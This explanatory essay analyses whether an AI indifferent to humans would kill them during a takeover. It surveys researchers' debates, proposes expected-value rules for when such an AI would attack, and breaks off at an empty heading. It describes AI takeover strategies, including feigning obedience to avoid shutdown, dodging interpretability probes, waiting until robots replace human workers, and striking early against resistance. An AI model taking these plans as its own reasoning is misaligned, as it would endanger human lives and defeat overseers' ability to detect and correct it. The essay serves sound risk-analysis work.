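# Would an AI indifferent to humans avoid or ignore mass human deaths?

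## What an indifferent AI is and how human deaths enter its decisions

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have long asked what would happen to people if an AI took control of the world in pursuit of goals its makers never intended. Many regard that outcome as a disaster however many people survive, but they disagree about how many would. Some expect an AI with no concern for humans to avoid mass killing because killing billions of people would take a lot of resources, be risky, and probably start a war. Others expect it to kill them without malice, much as a construction crew clears nests from a building site.

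Both groups are arguing about an indifferent AI, meaning one whose goals give no weight, positive or negative, to human life and death. Verbs such as "want" and "decide" describe how such a system ranks and selects plans, without implying that it has feelings.

### Indifference, hatred and slight concern

Misalignment is the most loosely defined term in this debate. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that some authors apply the word to an AI's goals and others to its behaviour. Their definitions share the idea that something about the system is unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. This is broad enough to include AIs that nobody worries about, such as Thorstad's example of one that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea.

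People fear an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He excludes cases where they acquire it by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. So takeover means that humans lose power without having agreed to it, whether or not anyone dies.

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves another goal. An AI built to prove theorems, for example, would want electricity only because it needs it to prove them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that a few intermediate aims, such as gaining power and resources, would help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad agrees that power is useful but argues that an agent may still refuse to harm others to get it. Money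 would serve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that anyone who predicts that AIs will disempower humanity must also show that they will be "so utterly unconcerned with the consequences" that they would do it despite the harm to people.

By definition, an indifferent AI does not care about human deaths. Thorstad's objection concerns how likely anyone is to build such an AI, which matters a good deal for the overall risk but does not settle what the AI would do.

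An indifferent AI can harm people without being hostile to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that asking whether AI will hate humanity offers little guidance, because a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour without malevolence. Thorstad quotes an illustration from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, since that is the quickest way to run the trials. The goal is kind, but the system gives no weight to the harm it does to people while pursuing it.

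The best-known statement of the idea is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ...". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the remark into something closer to an argument, which John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) sets out in steps. The first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals unlike any human's, and would probably have instrumental reasons to gather resources without limit. Human bodies consist of useful resources, and people need more resources to stay alive.

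An AI that cares slightly about humans differs from both a hateful AI and an indifferent one. A hateful AI would spend resources to kill people, while an indifferent AI would spend none either to kill them or to save them. An AI with a small motivation to spare humans might give up a billionth of its resources to do so, which would be enough if sparing them took less than that. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that it would go so smoothly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI's other preferences would distort a small one, so that a system inclined to preserve humans would probably want to alter them first. Whether or not they are right, their argument concerns only AIs that care slightly and doesn't support claims about AIs that don't care at all.

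### The exchange between Soares and Christiano

The modern debate started with a forum exchange in 2023. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an AI with no interest in humans would destroy them. He reasoned that the AI could burn the biosphere for energy to finish its other work faster, that a shell of solar collectors around the sun would freeze the Earth in any case, and that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the AI would gain very little by killing people, perhaps a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh the gain. He thought the main question was whether an AI would have such a preference. Soares answered that this was a separate topic, and added a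 note to the post saying that it concerned only an AI "truly indifferent to humanity". He acknowledged that to show everyone will probably die, one must also show that AIs are unlikely to care about humans at all.

After that clarification, the two men disagreed more about how likely indifference is than about what it leads to. Christiano ranked deaths from pure indifference, in which the AI takes people apart for resources, below other causes, including war between rival AIs and killings by AIs too weak to win power safely without them. An indifferent AI could still kill people in either of those two ways, though, because neither requires any feeling about humans. Greenblatt finds it implausible that takeover almost certainly kills everyone, but he accepts a version of Soares's conditional claim, that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power, did not care about humans and had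 no outside incentive to keep them alive.

The phrase about outside incentives matters because indifference rules out only caring about humans. Another participant in the 2023 thread objected, it seems correctly, that Soares's clarification removes small preferences about humans but leaves instrumental reasons to spare them, such as trade, scientific interest, or caution about how other powerful beings might respond.

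### Two views of the incentives

On one view, these instrumental reasons are strong. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that is stronger than humans and chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. If it takes everything, people flee and its future income falls, so even without kindness it takes only some of what they produce. Greenblatt mentions a political reason, that killing fewer people may help an AI keep human allies through a transitional period. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) states the general principle that one should not expect an AI to try to disempower humanity if the drawbacks of doing so outweigh the benefits.

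The same paper gives the obvious reply that a sufficiently superior AI would find the attempt easy, so it would take few resources. Yudkowsky makes this reply most forcefully in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. The sum is trivial to Arnault, but he still keeps it because he doesn't share the goal of the person asking. Yudkowsky also argues that trade would not help unless humans could sell something that the AI could not get with fewer resources another way, including by putting the humans' own land and sunlight to another use.

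Much of this disagreement comes from imagining the AI at different moments. The economic model assumes that humans still produce something worth taking. Yudkowsky's essay starts after an AI can act freely throughout the solar system. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Joe Carlsmith notes that the classic arguments assume an AI able to take over very easily and by many different routes. He argues that the AI's trade-offs become much more complicated if that assumption is weakened.

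### The decision rule

Carlsmith treats the choice as a roughly expected-value calculation, and the same approach works for the narrower question of killing. Compare the AI's best plan that kills many people (the lethal plan) with its best plan that does not (the non-lethal plan). Each plan is worth its probability of gaining and keeping control, times the value of control, plus whatever other resources it brings in, minus its costs. Subtract one from the other, and the AI picks the lethal plan when

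**ΔP × V + R > C**

- ΔP is the lethal plan's probability of gaining and keeping control, minus the non-lethal plan's. It can be negative.
- V is the value of control to the AI, measured against having tried and failed.
- R is the extra resources that the lethal plan yields, including any time it saves.
- C is the extra cost of killing, such as weapons, lost human labour and damaged equipment.

The number of deaths is not a term in an indifferent AI's calculation. If we added one, equal to the number of deaths times a weight per death, the weight would be positive for a hateful AI, negative for an AI with slight concern, and zero for an indifferent AI. For the indifferent AI, the term would be zero even if all eight billion people died.

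Resistance belongs in ΔP to the extent that it lowers the AI's chance of winning, and only the remaining damage belongs in C. Counting the same resistance twice would make killing look less attractive than it is. C also includes damage to whatever the AI is trying to take. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom but can take it only by bombing it flat, and who would then rule a nuclear wasteland. The best non-lethal plan may be not to seek power at all, in which case C also includes whatever the AI would have gained under that plan.

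The rule also assumes that the AI reasons roughly in expected values and estimates its chances fairly well. Carlsmith makes the same assumptions and says they can be relaxed. Real systems may be more complicated. For example, an AI could be indifferent to deaths but have a trained aversion to deceiving people, which would give it an extra reason to avoid a lethal plan that depended on deception.

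To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose control is worth 1,000 units to the AI. The lethal plan would give it a 92% chance of control and the non-lethal plan 90%, so ΔP × V is 20. Killing people would also free land and energy worth 5 units, for a total gain of 25. But people still run the power stations, mines and chip factories, and the loss of their work accounts for most of C, which is 60 units. Because the gain is smaller than C, the AI chooses the non-lethal plan.

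Later, robots can do nearly all of that work, and C drops to 10. Because 25 is now greater than C, the same AI kills. Its goals haven't changed, and it still places no value on human life.

| Situation | ΔP × V | R | C | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human workers still needed | 20 | 5 | 60 | Spares people |
| Robots do the work | 20 | 5 | 10 | Kills |
| Robots do the work, but an attack would meet effective resistance | −10 | 5 | 10 | Spares people |

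The last row again changes only one number. Resistance cuts the lethal plan's chance of success from 92% to 89%, one point below the non-lethal plan's, which makes the lethal plan the worse choice. Each percentage point is worth 10 units here, twice the entire resource gain. That ratio is invented, but across a fairly wide range of cases where control is in doubt, small changes in the odds should far outweigh anything the AI could get from the land and bodies of the dead.

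### Stages of a takeover and kinds of death

The odds matter differently as a takeover proceeds. Bostrom's book divides the process into phases, two of which are summarized in *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group. The AI first prepares covertly while pretending to be nice. It then carries out its plan openly, and may start by killing the humans to remove opposition. For the question of human deaths, it is useful to add the period after these phases.

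Before the AI bids for power, humans can still switch it off, and a massacre would give them a strong reason to, so ΔP is sharply negative for most lethal plans. During the struggle, ΔP can be positive or negative, depending on whether killing removes opponents faster than it creates them. The AI has secure control once humans can no longer threaten its hold on power. From then on, ΔP is close to zero and V hardly matters, because the AI keeps control whether or not it kills. Its decision then depends on whether R or C is larger, even if both are very small. Yudkowsky's example of Arnault's $77 is about this stage, which is also when a small motivation to spare people, if the AI had one, would matter most.

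Greenblatt lists three main causes of mass human deaths from AI: killing that helps an AI gain or keep power, industrial expansion that makes the Earth unlivable, and an active wish to kill. An indifferent AI has no such wish, but it could still kill people intentionally as a means to something else, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI.

An indifferent AI could cause mass deaths as a side effect of industrial growth, without planning to kill anyone. It would compare rapid growth that wrecks the climate with slower growth that does not, and choose rapid growth if the time saved were worth more to it than whatever it would lose if the people died.

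Greenblatt counts deaths from failed attempts at power under his first cause, but they should be treated separately because the AI that kills people never gains control. An AI acts on its own estimate of ΔP, which can be wrong. Greenblatt notes that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic. Such an attempt could kill a large part of humanity and still leave the survivors in control.

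## Whether the AI still needs human workers

In the invented example above, most of what the AI lost by killing people was their labour. How much an AI would lose in practice depends on how many people it needs to keep it running. Researchers writing in Scientific American listed four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity. It would have to have that objective, control the weapons or factories involved, be able to persuade people to help and keep quiet, and be able to carry on without human support. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on how AIs might displace people, treats automating the economy as harder than the killing itself, because an AI that inherited an economy full of manual jobs would have nobody left to do them.

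### Killing everyone as suicide

The research group AI Impacts made this case in detail in a post that also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose.

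The AI's first problem would be electricity. Data centres draw on a grid whose power plants people run, and people make and install the replacements when parts of the grid break. The chips also wear out. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with steps spread across continents and only a few companies at each. Much of the knowledge isn't written down, so engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

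An AI that killed these people would therefore destroy the system that sustains it. In the decision rule, lost labour normally raises C. But if the loss would eventually shut the AI down, it counts in ΔP instead and makes ΔP steeply negative, because the AI would no longer control anything.

AI Impacts argues that a clever enough AI might work out how to do all this by itself, but it could not be confident of that until it had done the work, so killing everyone first would stake its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn.

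The AI could first practise work such as making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice, since this is much easier to detect than lying about its goals. The AI could also enslave or persuade skilled workers until it had learned their skills. But it would need all the relevant workers, who live in many countries, to cooperate, and AI Impacts expects this to be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group.

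AI Impacts grants that an AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, but such an AI would also have less reason to gather power and kill everyone. Humans do sometimes commit murder-suicide, so AI Impacts still considers this a real danger, though a lesser one.

The answer about practice now looks the weakest of these. AI companies and chipmakers would welcome machines that could run a chip factory, so an AI would have little need to learn the work in secret. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, expects these firms to race to automate their own operations once AI can handle them. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a scenario in which military rivalry adds to the pressure to automate, and an AI perhaps engineers a war so that the great powers automate faster.

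A commenter on an AI Impacts blog post objected to its whole approach. The commenter thought it obvious that an AI would need the Earth to stay habitable for some time, and said the interesting question is how long. Answering it, the commenter wrote, requires one to "think from the AI's perspective" and look for ways around each obstacle, which in the commenter's view the post never tries to do. The commenter suggested starting with a person who has as much influence as people might soon give an AI, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking how that person could help an AI keep running without humans. The officer could, for example, approve a stockpile of spare chips or a data centre with its own power plant, and few colleagues would find either suspicious.

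Participants in other online debates have gone further and argued that an AI could live off what people left behind. In one version, the AI starts with a single chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots on an otherwise empty Earth. It collects chips from houses and data centres and builds more robots from spare parts. Later it makes new chips with much simpler machines, using a method far too slow for any human company. Sceptics reply that the grid would fail within days and that each generation of robots built from scrap would be less reliable than the last. One sceptic who had raised the grid problem conceded that an AI with its own solar power could probably rebuild, though slowly and painfully. Even so, the AI would be taking a large gamble, which it could avoid by waiting for better robots unless waiting were also dangerous.

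All of this assumes that the AI understands its own needs. One LessWrong commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* thinks that any AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent. Another worries about a much weaker system that gains control of computers and power supplies through hacking or persuasion, does terrible damage, and discovers only later that nobody is left to maintain it. That system's need for workers would not have protected anyone, because the system recognized it too late.

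### What would end the dependence

Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, says AI would stop depending on humans once there was a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AIs, robots and industry that could keep making more AIs indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power plants and data centres. For the population to grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. The ability to do this would not be enough, because if people were still maintaining the power plants when they died, even a very capable AI might struggle to build and deploy the robots it needed in time.

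In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at under 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

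Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots exist but aren't yet very useful. Cotra believes manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of them. She suspects the main problem is the software that controls them, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee worries more about the robots' bodies. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades. A prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

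How soon robots could replace human workers depends partly on how long the robots last and who repairs them. Suppose manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They would have built about 10 million after ten years and 41 million after twelve. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs, so robots would reach a similar number in a little over a decade. But if each robot lasted only a few months, most of the 41 million would be scrap by then, and people would probably still be fixing the rest.

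Lee also expects companies to prefer cheaper, specialised machines. A robot fixed to a factory floor might do 95% to 99% of a job while a person carries parts to it or repairs it. This could raise output enormously while still requiring some workers. He assumes that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that the remaining work requires the kind of expertise AI Impacts describes. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs will get better at working things out by trial and error. She would like someone to map the whole chain, from mines to power plants, and record which steps still need people.

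Estimates of chip lifetimes differ just as much. AI Impacts estimates five to seven years, while people who think an AI could keep running on existing equipment say that GPUs can last for decades if they stay cool and free of dust. The two figures may describe different conditions, since a company can run its chips hard and buy new ones, whereas an AI with no way to replace them would presumably treat them carefully. If the longer estimate is right, an AI would have decades to learn chipmaking, and electricity and repairs would be more urgent problems.

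Robots may not be the only way for an AI to stop depending on human workers. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, which would bypass most of the present supply chain. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some alternative, but suspects that a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

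### A smaller human workforce

An AI could also reduce the number of people it needs long before that number reaches zero. Cotra describes workers who wear head cameras and earpieces and do physical tasks as an AI instructs them, relying on its expertise. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could fill the gaps left by millions of robots, but Lee thinks it would take far more because the remaining tasks are spread all over the world. For example, if the AI needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine there.

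Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), points out that an AI may gain power largely through peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. An AI with money can hire people, most of whom need never learn who employs them. It could also persuade or coerce people to work for it. Cotra says that as the number of people it needs falls into the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes much more important to how a takeover might go. One LessWrong commenter imagines an AI controlling a fraction of today's population through implants, and expects that the fastest and least resource-intensive path to independence would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations.

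An indifferent AI that needs some human workers has a reason to keep those workers alive. Even if it needed 80 million, they would be only 1% of the world's population. This need would protect a technician at a Taiwanese chip factory but not a retired teacher in a country with no chip industry.

The AI would need more people than a count of essential jobs suggests, because technicians need food, medicine and eventually successors. A weapon such as an engineered virus might also kill people the AI wanted to keep, and the survivors might refuse to work for whatever had killed their families. These problems could make killing everyone else a bad plan while the AI needs tens of millions of people in many countries. They would matter much less if it needed only a few thousand people whom it could gather in one place.

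Even workers the AI needs may have little bargaining power. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to show that if an AI can buy the same labour from several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, because the groups undercut one another. They can avoid this by acting together, as a union does, or by controlling something the AI cannot get elsewhere.

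Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a related result by treating AIs as an evolving population. In their model, AIs that use all their resources to copy themselves harm people, and some AIs depend on people to restore them after failures. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer AIs, so the AI population also weakens and does less damage. Under the model's assumptions, this stops AIs from driving the human population to zero, although the population can still fall.

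### The argument from mutual benefit

Lo and Zhao start from the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Modern versions of this argument often draw on biology. People could wipe out bees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander close to their young, which would be easy prey. The wolves leave the young alone, apparently because the monkeys' presence helps them catch rodents, and the monkeys may gain some protection from other predators. None of these relationships requires one species to care about the other. Gregory Stock, whose recent book on AI draws on evolutionary biology, similarly argues in Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that a future AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful. An AI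 might even keep people who are useless to it now in case they became valuable later, although a fairly small population would be enough for that.

Yudkowsky's objection to trade, that an AI could probably get the same things more efficiently another way, applies here too. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the online companion to his book with Soares, illustrates it with farm animals. People keep animals when they have no better source of what the animals provide, but they seldom treat them well. Chickens are still the most efficient way to make eggs, so people still keep them, but factory farms do so in miserable conditions, and breeders have produced meat birds with breasts so heavy that some cannot walk. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows.

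Mohseni gives the example of the United States losing most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Farmers had no grudge against horses, but feeding them was no longer profitable. The example shows that past usefulness gives little protection. The comparison is limited, though, because owners controlled how many foals were born, and a population can shrink through fewer births without any mass killing.

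His model makes the turning point precise. Let θ be the share of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. Human cooperation then adds 1 − θ, and an AI with no concern for people will give up at most that share of resources to get it. Trade can leave people as well off as they were before AI only if

**1 − θ > x**

where x is the share of resources they need to reach that standard, or the share needed to keep the workforce going if that is larger. If the AI could produce 70% of its output alone, it would pay up to 30% for help. People who needed 20% could still do well. If it could produce 90% alone, the most it would pay is 10%, and they could not. The AI's raw capability does not appear in the condition at all, so a brilliant AI that depends on people may be a better trading partner than a mediocre one that doesn't. Even when a good deal is possible, though, an AI with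 strong bargaining power may pay only enough to keep people working.

Some economists appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith uses this principle to argue that well-paid human jobs could survive because the supply of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that human work must also be worth more than the resources people need, and Smith himself allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people and build more AI. Competition between AIs helps humans only to a limited extent. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* considers an AI that is too strong for humans to punish but must still compete with rivals for what humans produce. In Mohseni's model, this competition raises the human share, but never above 1 − θ, which falls to zero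 as the AIs become independent.

Losing its need for people does not by itself give an AI a reason to kill them. Mohseni accepts that an AI able to get everything it wants without disturbing what people have could leave them alone, as people do with most species in the sea. He also judges outcomes by whether people live as well as they did before AI, and they could fall far below that standard and still survive. But an AI that wants more land, energy and materials would compete with people for them.

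## The risk that an attack fails or provokes resistance

An AI that competes with people for land and energy could try to kill them, but the attempt might fail. Until the AI has secure control, people still have armies, computers it does not run, and ways to switch it off. Under the decision rule, even a small fall in its chance of winning (ΔP) can outweigh all it would gain from the deaths.

### What an attack gives away

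Before it attacks, a misaligned AI benefits from people's uncertainty about it. AI 2027, a fictional forecast that a small group of researchers published in 2025, builds much of its plot on this. An American company called OpenBrain trains a system, Agent-4, whose drives amount to doing more AI research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about the preferences of insects, so it is close to an indifferent AI. About 300,000 copies run at roughly fifty times the speed of human thought. Yet Agent-4 mostly does its assigned work and never tries to escape from its data centre, because the company keeps trusting it with more as long as it looks obedient. It will soon design its own successor, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4.

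OpenBrain has some evidence of the danger. Probes of the model's internal workings raise alarms when Agent-4 considers deceiving the company or taking over the world, but they also raise false alarms, so anyone who wants to continue can dismiss the real ones. Officials have already agreed to have a system for the emergency shutdown of data centres where someone detects suspicious activity. Diplomats have wondered whether the United States and China could halt research together if evidence emerged of an AI going rogue. A mass killing, or a failed attempt at one, could quickly provide that evidence.

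An attack could also drive away the AI's human helpers. Some of these people would be working for the AI without knowing it, and others might have sided with it for money or national advantage. Few of them would have agreed to take part in mass killing. An AI that took over one country with human help would presumably still want that help while the rest of the world remained outside its control.

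*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many also thought that current capabilities would be insufficient. If a rogue AI was responsible, they said, it might have spread through so many computer systems that an effective response would be nearly impossible.

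These results weaken the claim that an attack would unite everyone against the AI. If the AI could hide its role in the attack, governments might retaliate against one another first. But the exercise was about a cyberattack, and investigators would presumably work much harder to find the culprit if large numbers of people were dying. Relying on confusion about who was responsible would also give the AI's plan another way to fail.

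An attack by a present-day AI looks likely to fail. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's AIs are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. An AI that understood this would wait, but some might not understand it. Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

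### Waiting until killing hardly matters

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the United States keeps racing China and the AI kills everyone, but only once it has built enough robots to carry on without people. For about three months before the attack, it expands around the humans, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It attacks in mid-2030, when it finds the remaining people too much of an obstacle.

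Greenblatt, replying to a comment on his notes about takeover deaths, argued that this final massacre barely changed the AI's chance of taking over. He wrote that killing large numbers of people at any earlier point would only have made the outcome less predictable and risked a stronger response, while the AI could keep building power without doing so.

He uses "variance" to mean a wider spread of possible outcomes. An AI that reasons in expected values has no reason to avoid variance for its own sake. But suppose its gradual plan already has a 95% chance of success. A sudden attack could raise that chance by at most five percentage points and could lower it by as many as 95. The AI has less to gain from an attack as its gradual plan becomes more likely to succeed.

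Under the decision rule, the AI in the race ending waits until ΔP is close to zero and robots have lowered C. The deciding factor is then R, the land and time it gains by removing people who are in its way. The killing therefore belongs more with industrial expansion than with the struggle for power, although it is deliberate.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that even this late attack would work so smoothly. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that the technology in the story gives humanity powers far beyond today's, and argues that if both sides get them, the attack is far from certain to succeed.

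His objection gives the AI another reason to wait. If the humans of 2030 had good defences, an AI that was winning anyway would be risking everything for more land to build on. It would do better to leave people alone until it was sure an attack would work. Greenblatt's account is less vulnerable to this objection than the story itself, because it doesn't depend on the attack working.

Greenblatt also asks whether killing 90% of people would give an AI better odds of takeover than killing 30%, which he discusses as the marginal returns to death. Most people could do little to stop a powerful AI. If an attack had already broken every army and government that could organise resistance, further deaths might add almost nothing to the AI's chances. They might even lower its chances by convincing survivors that surrender was pointless.

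How much further killing would improve the chance of control matters more for an indifferent AI than for a human general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that control is worth 1,000 units, so each percentage point is worth 10. Killing 30% of people raises the AI's chance of control from 80% to 88%. Killing another 60%, nearly five billion people, raises it to 88.5%, a gain worth 5 units. A human leader who felt any horror at the deaths would presumably stop. An indifferent AI would go on if the labour, equipment and everything else it gave up for the additional killing were worth less than 5 units. So diminishing returns would protect the remaining people only if the gain from killing them were worth less than what the AI would give up to do it.

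### The case for striking early

Several readers of Greenblatt's notes thought he had underestimated how dangerous waiting could be for an AI. One commenter considered killing to make takeover easier by far the most plausible route to extinction or something near it. An AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry that people might launch missiles, sabotage its equipment or build a rival AI. Once it had enough robots, killing nearly everyone would remove these threats at once and make the rest of its plan much easier to reason about. On this view, an AI could safely spare people during a takeover only if it had become so powerful, so quickly, that they could no longer threaten it.

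A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Let s be the chance that a sudden lethal attack wins control. Let h be the chance, in each year of waiting, that people or rival AIs discover or defeat the gradual plan, and suppose the plan needs n years and then succeeds. Looking only at the odds of control, the AI should strike at once if

**s > (1 − h)ⁿ**

Suppose an AI must choose between an attack with a 90% chance of success and a gradual plan that takes five years. If the gradual plan has a 1% risk of failing each year, it succeeds about 95% of the time, so the AI waits. If the yearly risk is 3%, the plan succeeds only about 86% of the time, so the AI attacks. The choice changes at a yearly risk of about 2%. Nobody can estimate this risk to within a percentage point, which may be why thoughtful people reach opposite conclusions from similar premises.

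A more capable AI is better at attacking, but it is also better at hiding and at seeing threats coming, so a weaker AI may not always kill more readily. A very weak AI has a poor chance with either plan. The danger is greatest in between, when the AI could probably win a sudden fight but could not be confident of staying ahead for years. In his notes, Greenblatt agrees with his critics in expecting less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to make success very likely by other means.

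Rival AIs increase the danger each one faces every year. Another commenter pointed out that when several misaligned AIs exist, each has a reason to move quickly, because a competitor with different goals might move first. A risky plan looks better if the alternative is losing to a rival. The commenter thought the same pressure would apply to AIs that faithfully served competing groups of humans.

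Greenblatt did not accept that nearly any AI without total dominance would benefit from wiping people out. He argued that people might respond effectively, and that the AI might be able to increase its control slowly instead. Others go further and doubt that AIs would need violence at all. They argue that very capable AIs may come to hold most of the world's wealth and power in the same ways that people do, and that the constraints that usually stop people from launching coups would still exist if the plotters were AIs. This is plausible for AIs that do well under existing rules, but it is less reassuring about an AI that expects people to retrain it or switch it off, because that AI has limited time to act.

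### The comparison with coups

Human coups are the closest thing to a precedent. Greenblatt calls them surprisingly bloodless and thinks avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. He was moderately persuaded by the observation that coups usually kill a much smaller share of a country's people than some forecasts of AI takeover imply. He thinks the lesson also applies to AIs.

Coup plotters need to take over a few offices, communications and the chain of command while most of the armed forces wait to see who wins. Shooting into crowds would force those forces to choose a side. In Portugal in 1974, officers overthrew a decades-old dictatorship, and only a handful of people died.

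Critics object that the plotters intend to rule the population, tax them and live among them, so each death leaves the plotters with less to gain. An AI with robots needs nothing from the population. One commenter complained that Greenblatt was confusing control of a government with control of the governed, and that only the first was relevant to an AI.

Greenblatt answered that some coup leaders hardly need the population either. In a country whose wealth comes mainly from minerals, a regime can get by with very few citizens. A critic replied that such a regime must still sell the minerals, and that foreign governments have imposed sanctions on regimes that killed even a few thousand people. An AI that did not depend on foreign trade would have no reason to fear sanctions. Greenblatt conceded a more basic difference, which is that indiscriminate killing rarely helps human plotters but might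 help an AI.

The concession is important, but the comparison is still useful. Coup leaders avoid bloodshed partly because they want subjects and trading partners, and partly because killing people risks pushing the undecided into resistance. The first reason would disappear as AIs became self-sufficient, but the second would last as long as undecided people could affect the outcome. An AI with its own forces might face less of this risk, since soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their compatriots and robots under its control presumably would not refuse.

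Counting only the deaths during a seizure of power can also be misleading. In Indonesia, an attempted coup in 1965 killed six generals and a few others. General Suharto rose to power while crushing it, and over the following months the army and allied militias killed at least half a million people whom they accused of being communists or supporting them. Suharto wanted a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, but these people were killed anyway. The comparison with coups is some evidence of how leaders take power, but it is weak evidence of how they later treat a group they regard as a threat.

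### What indiscriminate violence does to resistance

Studies of civil wars give conflicting answers on whether massacres provoke resistance or crush it. The political scientist Jason Lyall examined the Russian war in Chechnya in his 2009 paper *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* He matched villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not, and compared insurgent attacks before and after the shelling. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others, although Lyall, like many scholars at the time, had expected a backlash.

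Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín found the opposite in South Vietnam, where American bombing increased the military and political activity of the communist insurgents. Their 2018 paper, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, compares hamlets whose security scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. The military used a computer to calculate each score and round it to a whole grade, so hamlets with almost identical scores could get different grades, and those with worse grades received more bombs. The comparison therefore comes close to an experiment.

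So attacks sometimes provoke resistance, but not always. Both studies measure what happened over months or years in villages where most people survived and could choose between helping the insurgents and staying out of the fighting. People facing an AI that was trying to kill all of them would not have that choice, which should make resistance more likely. It also means the numbers from Chechnya and Vietnam cannot be applied to an AI takeover.

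### How hard it would be to kill everyone

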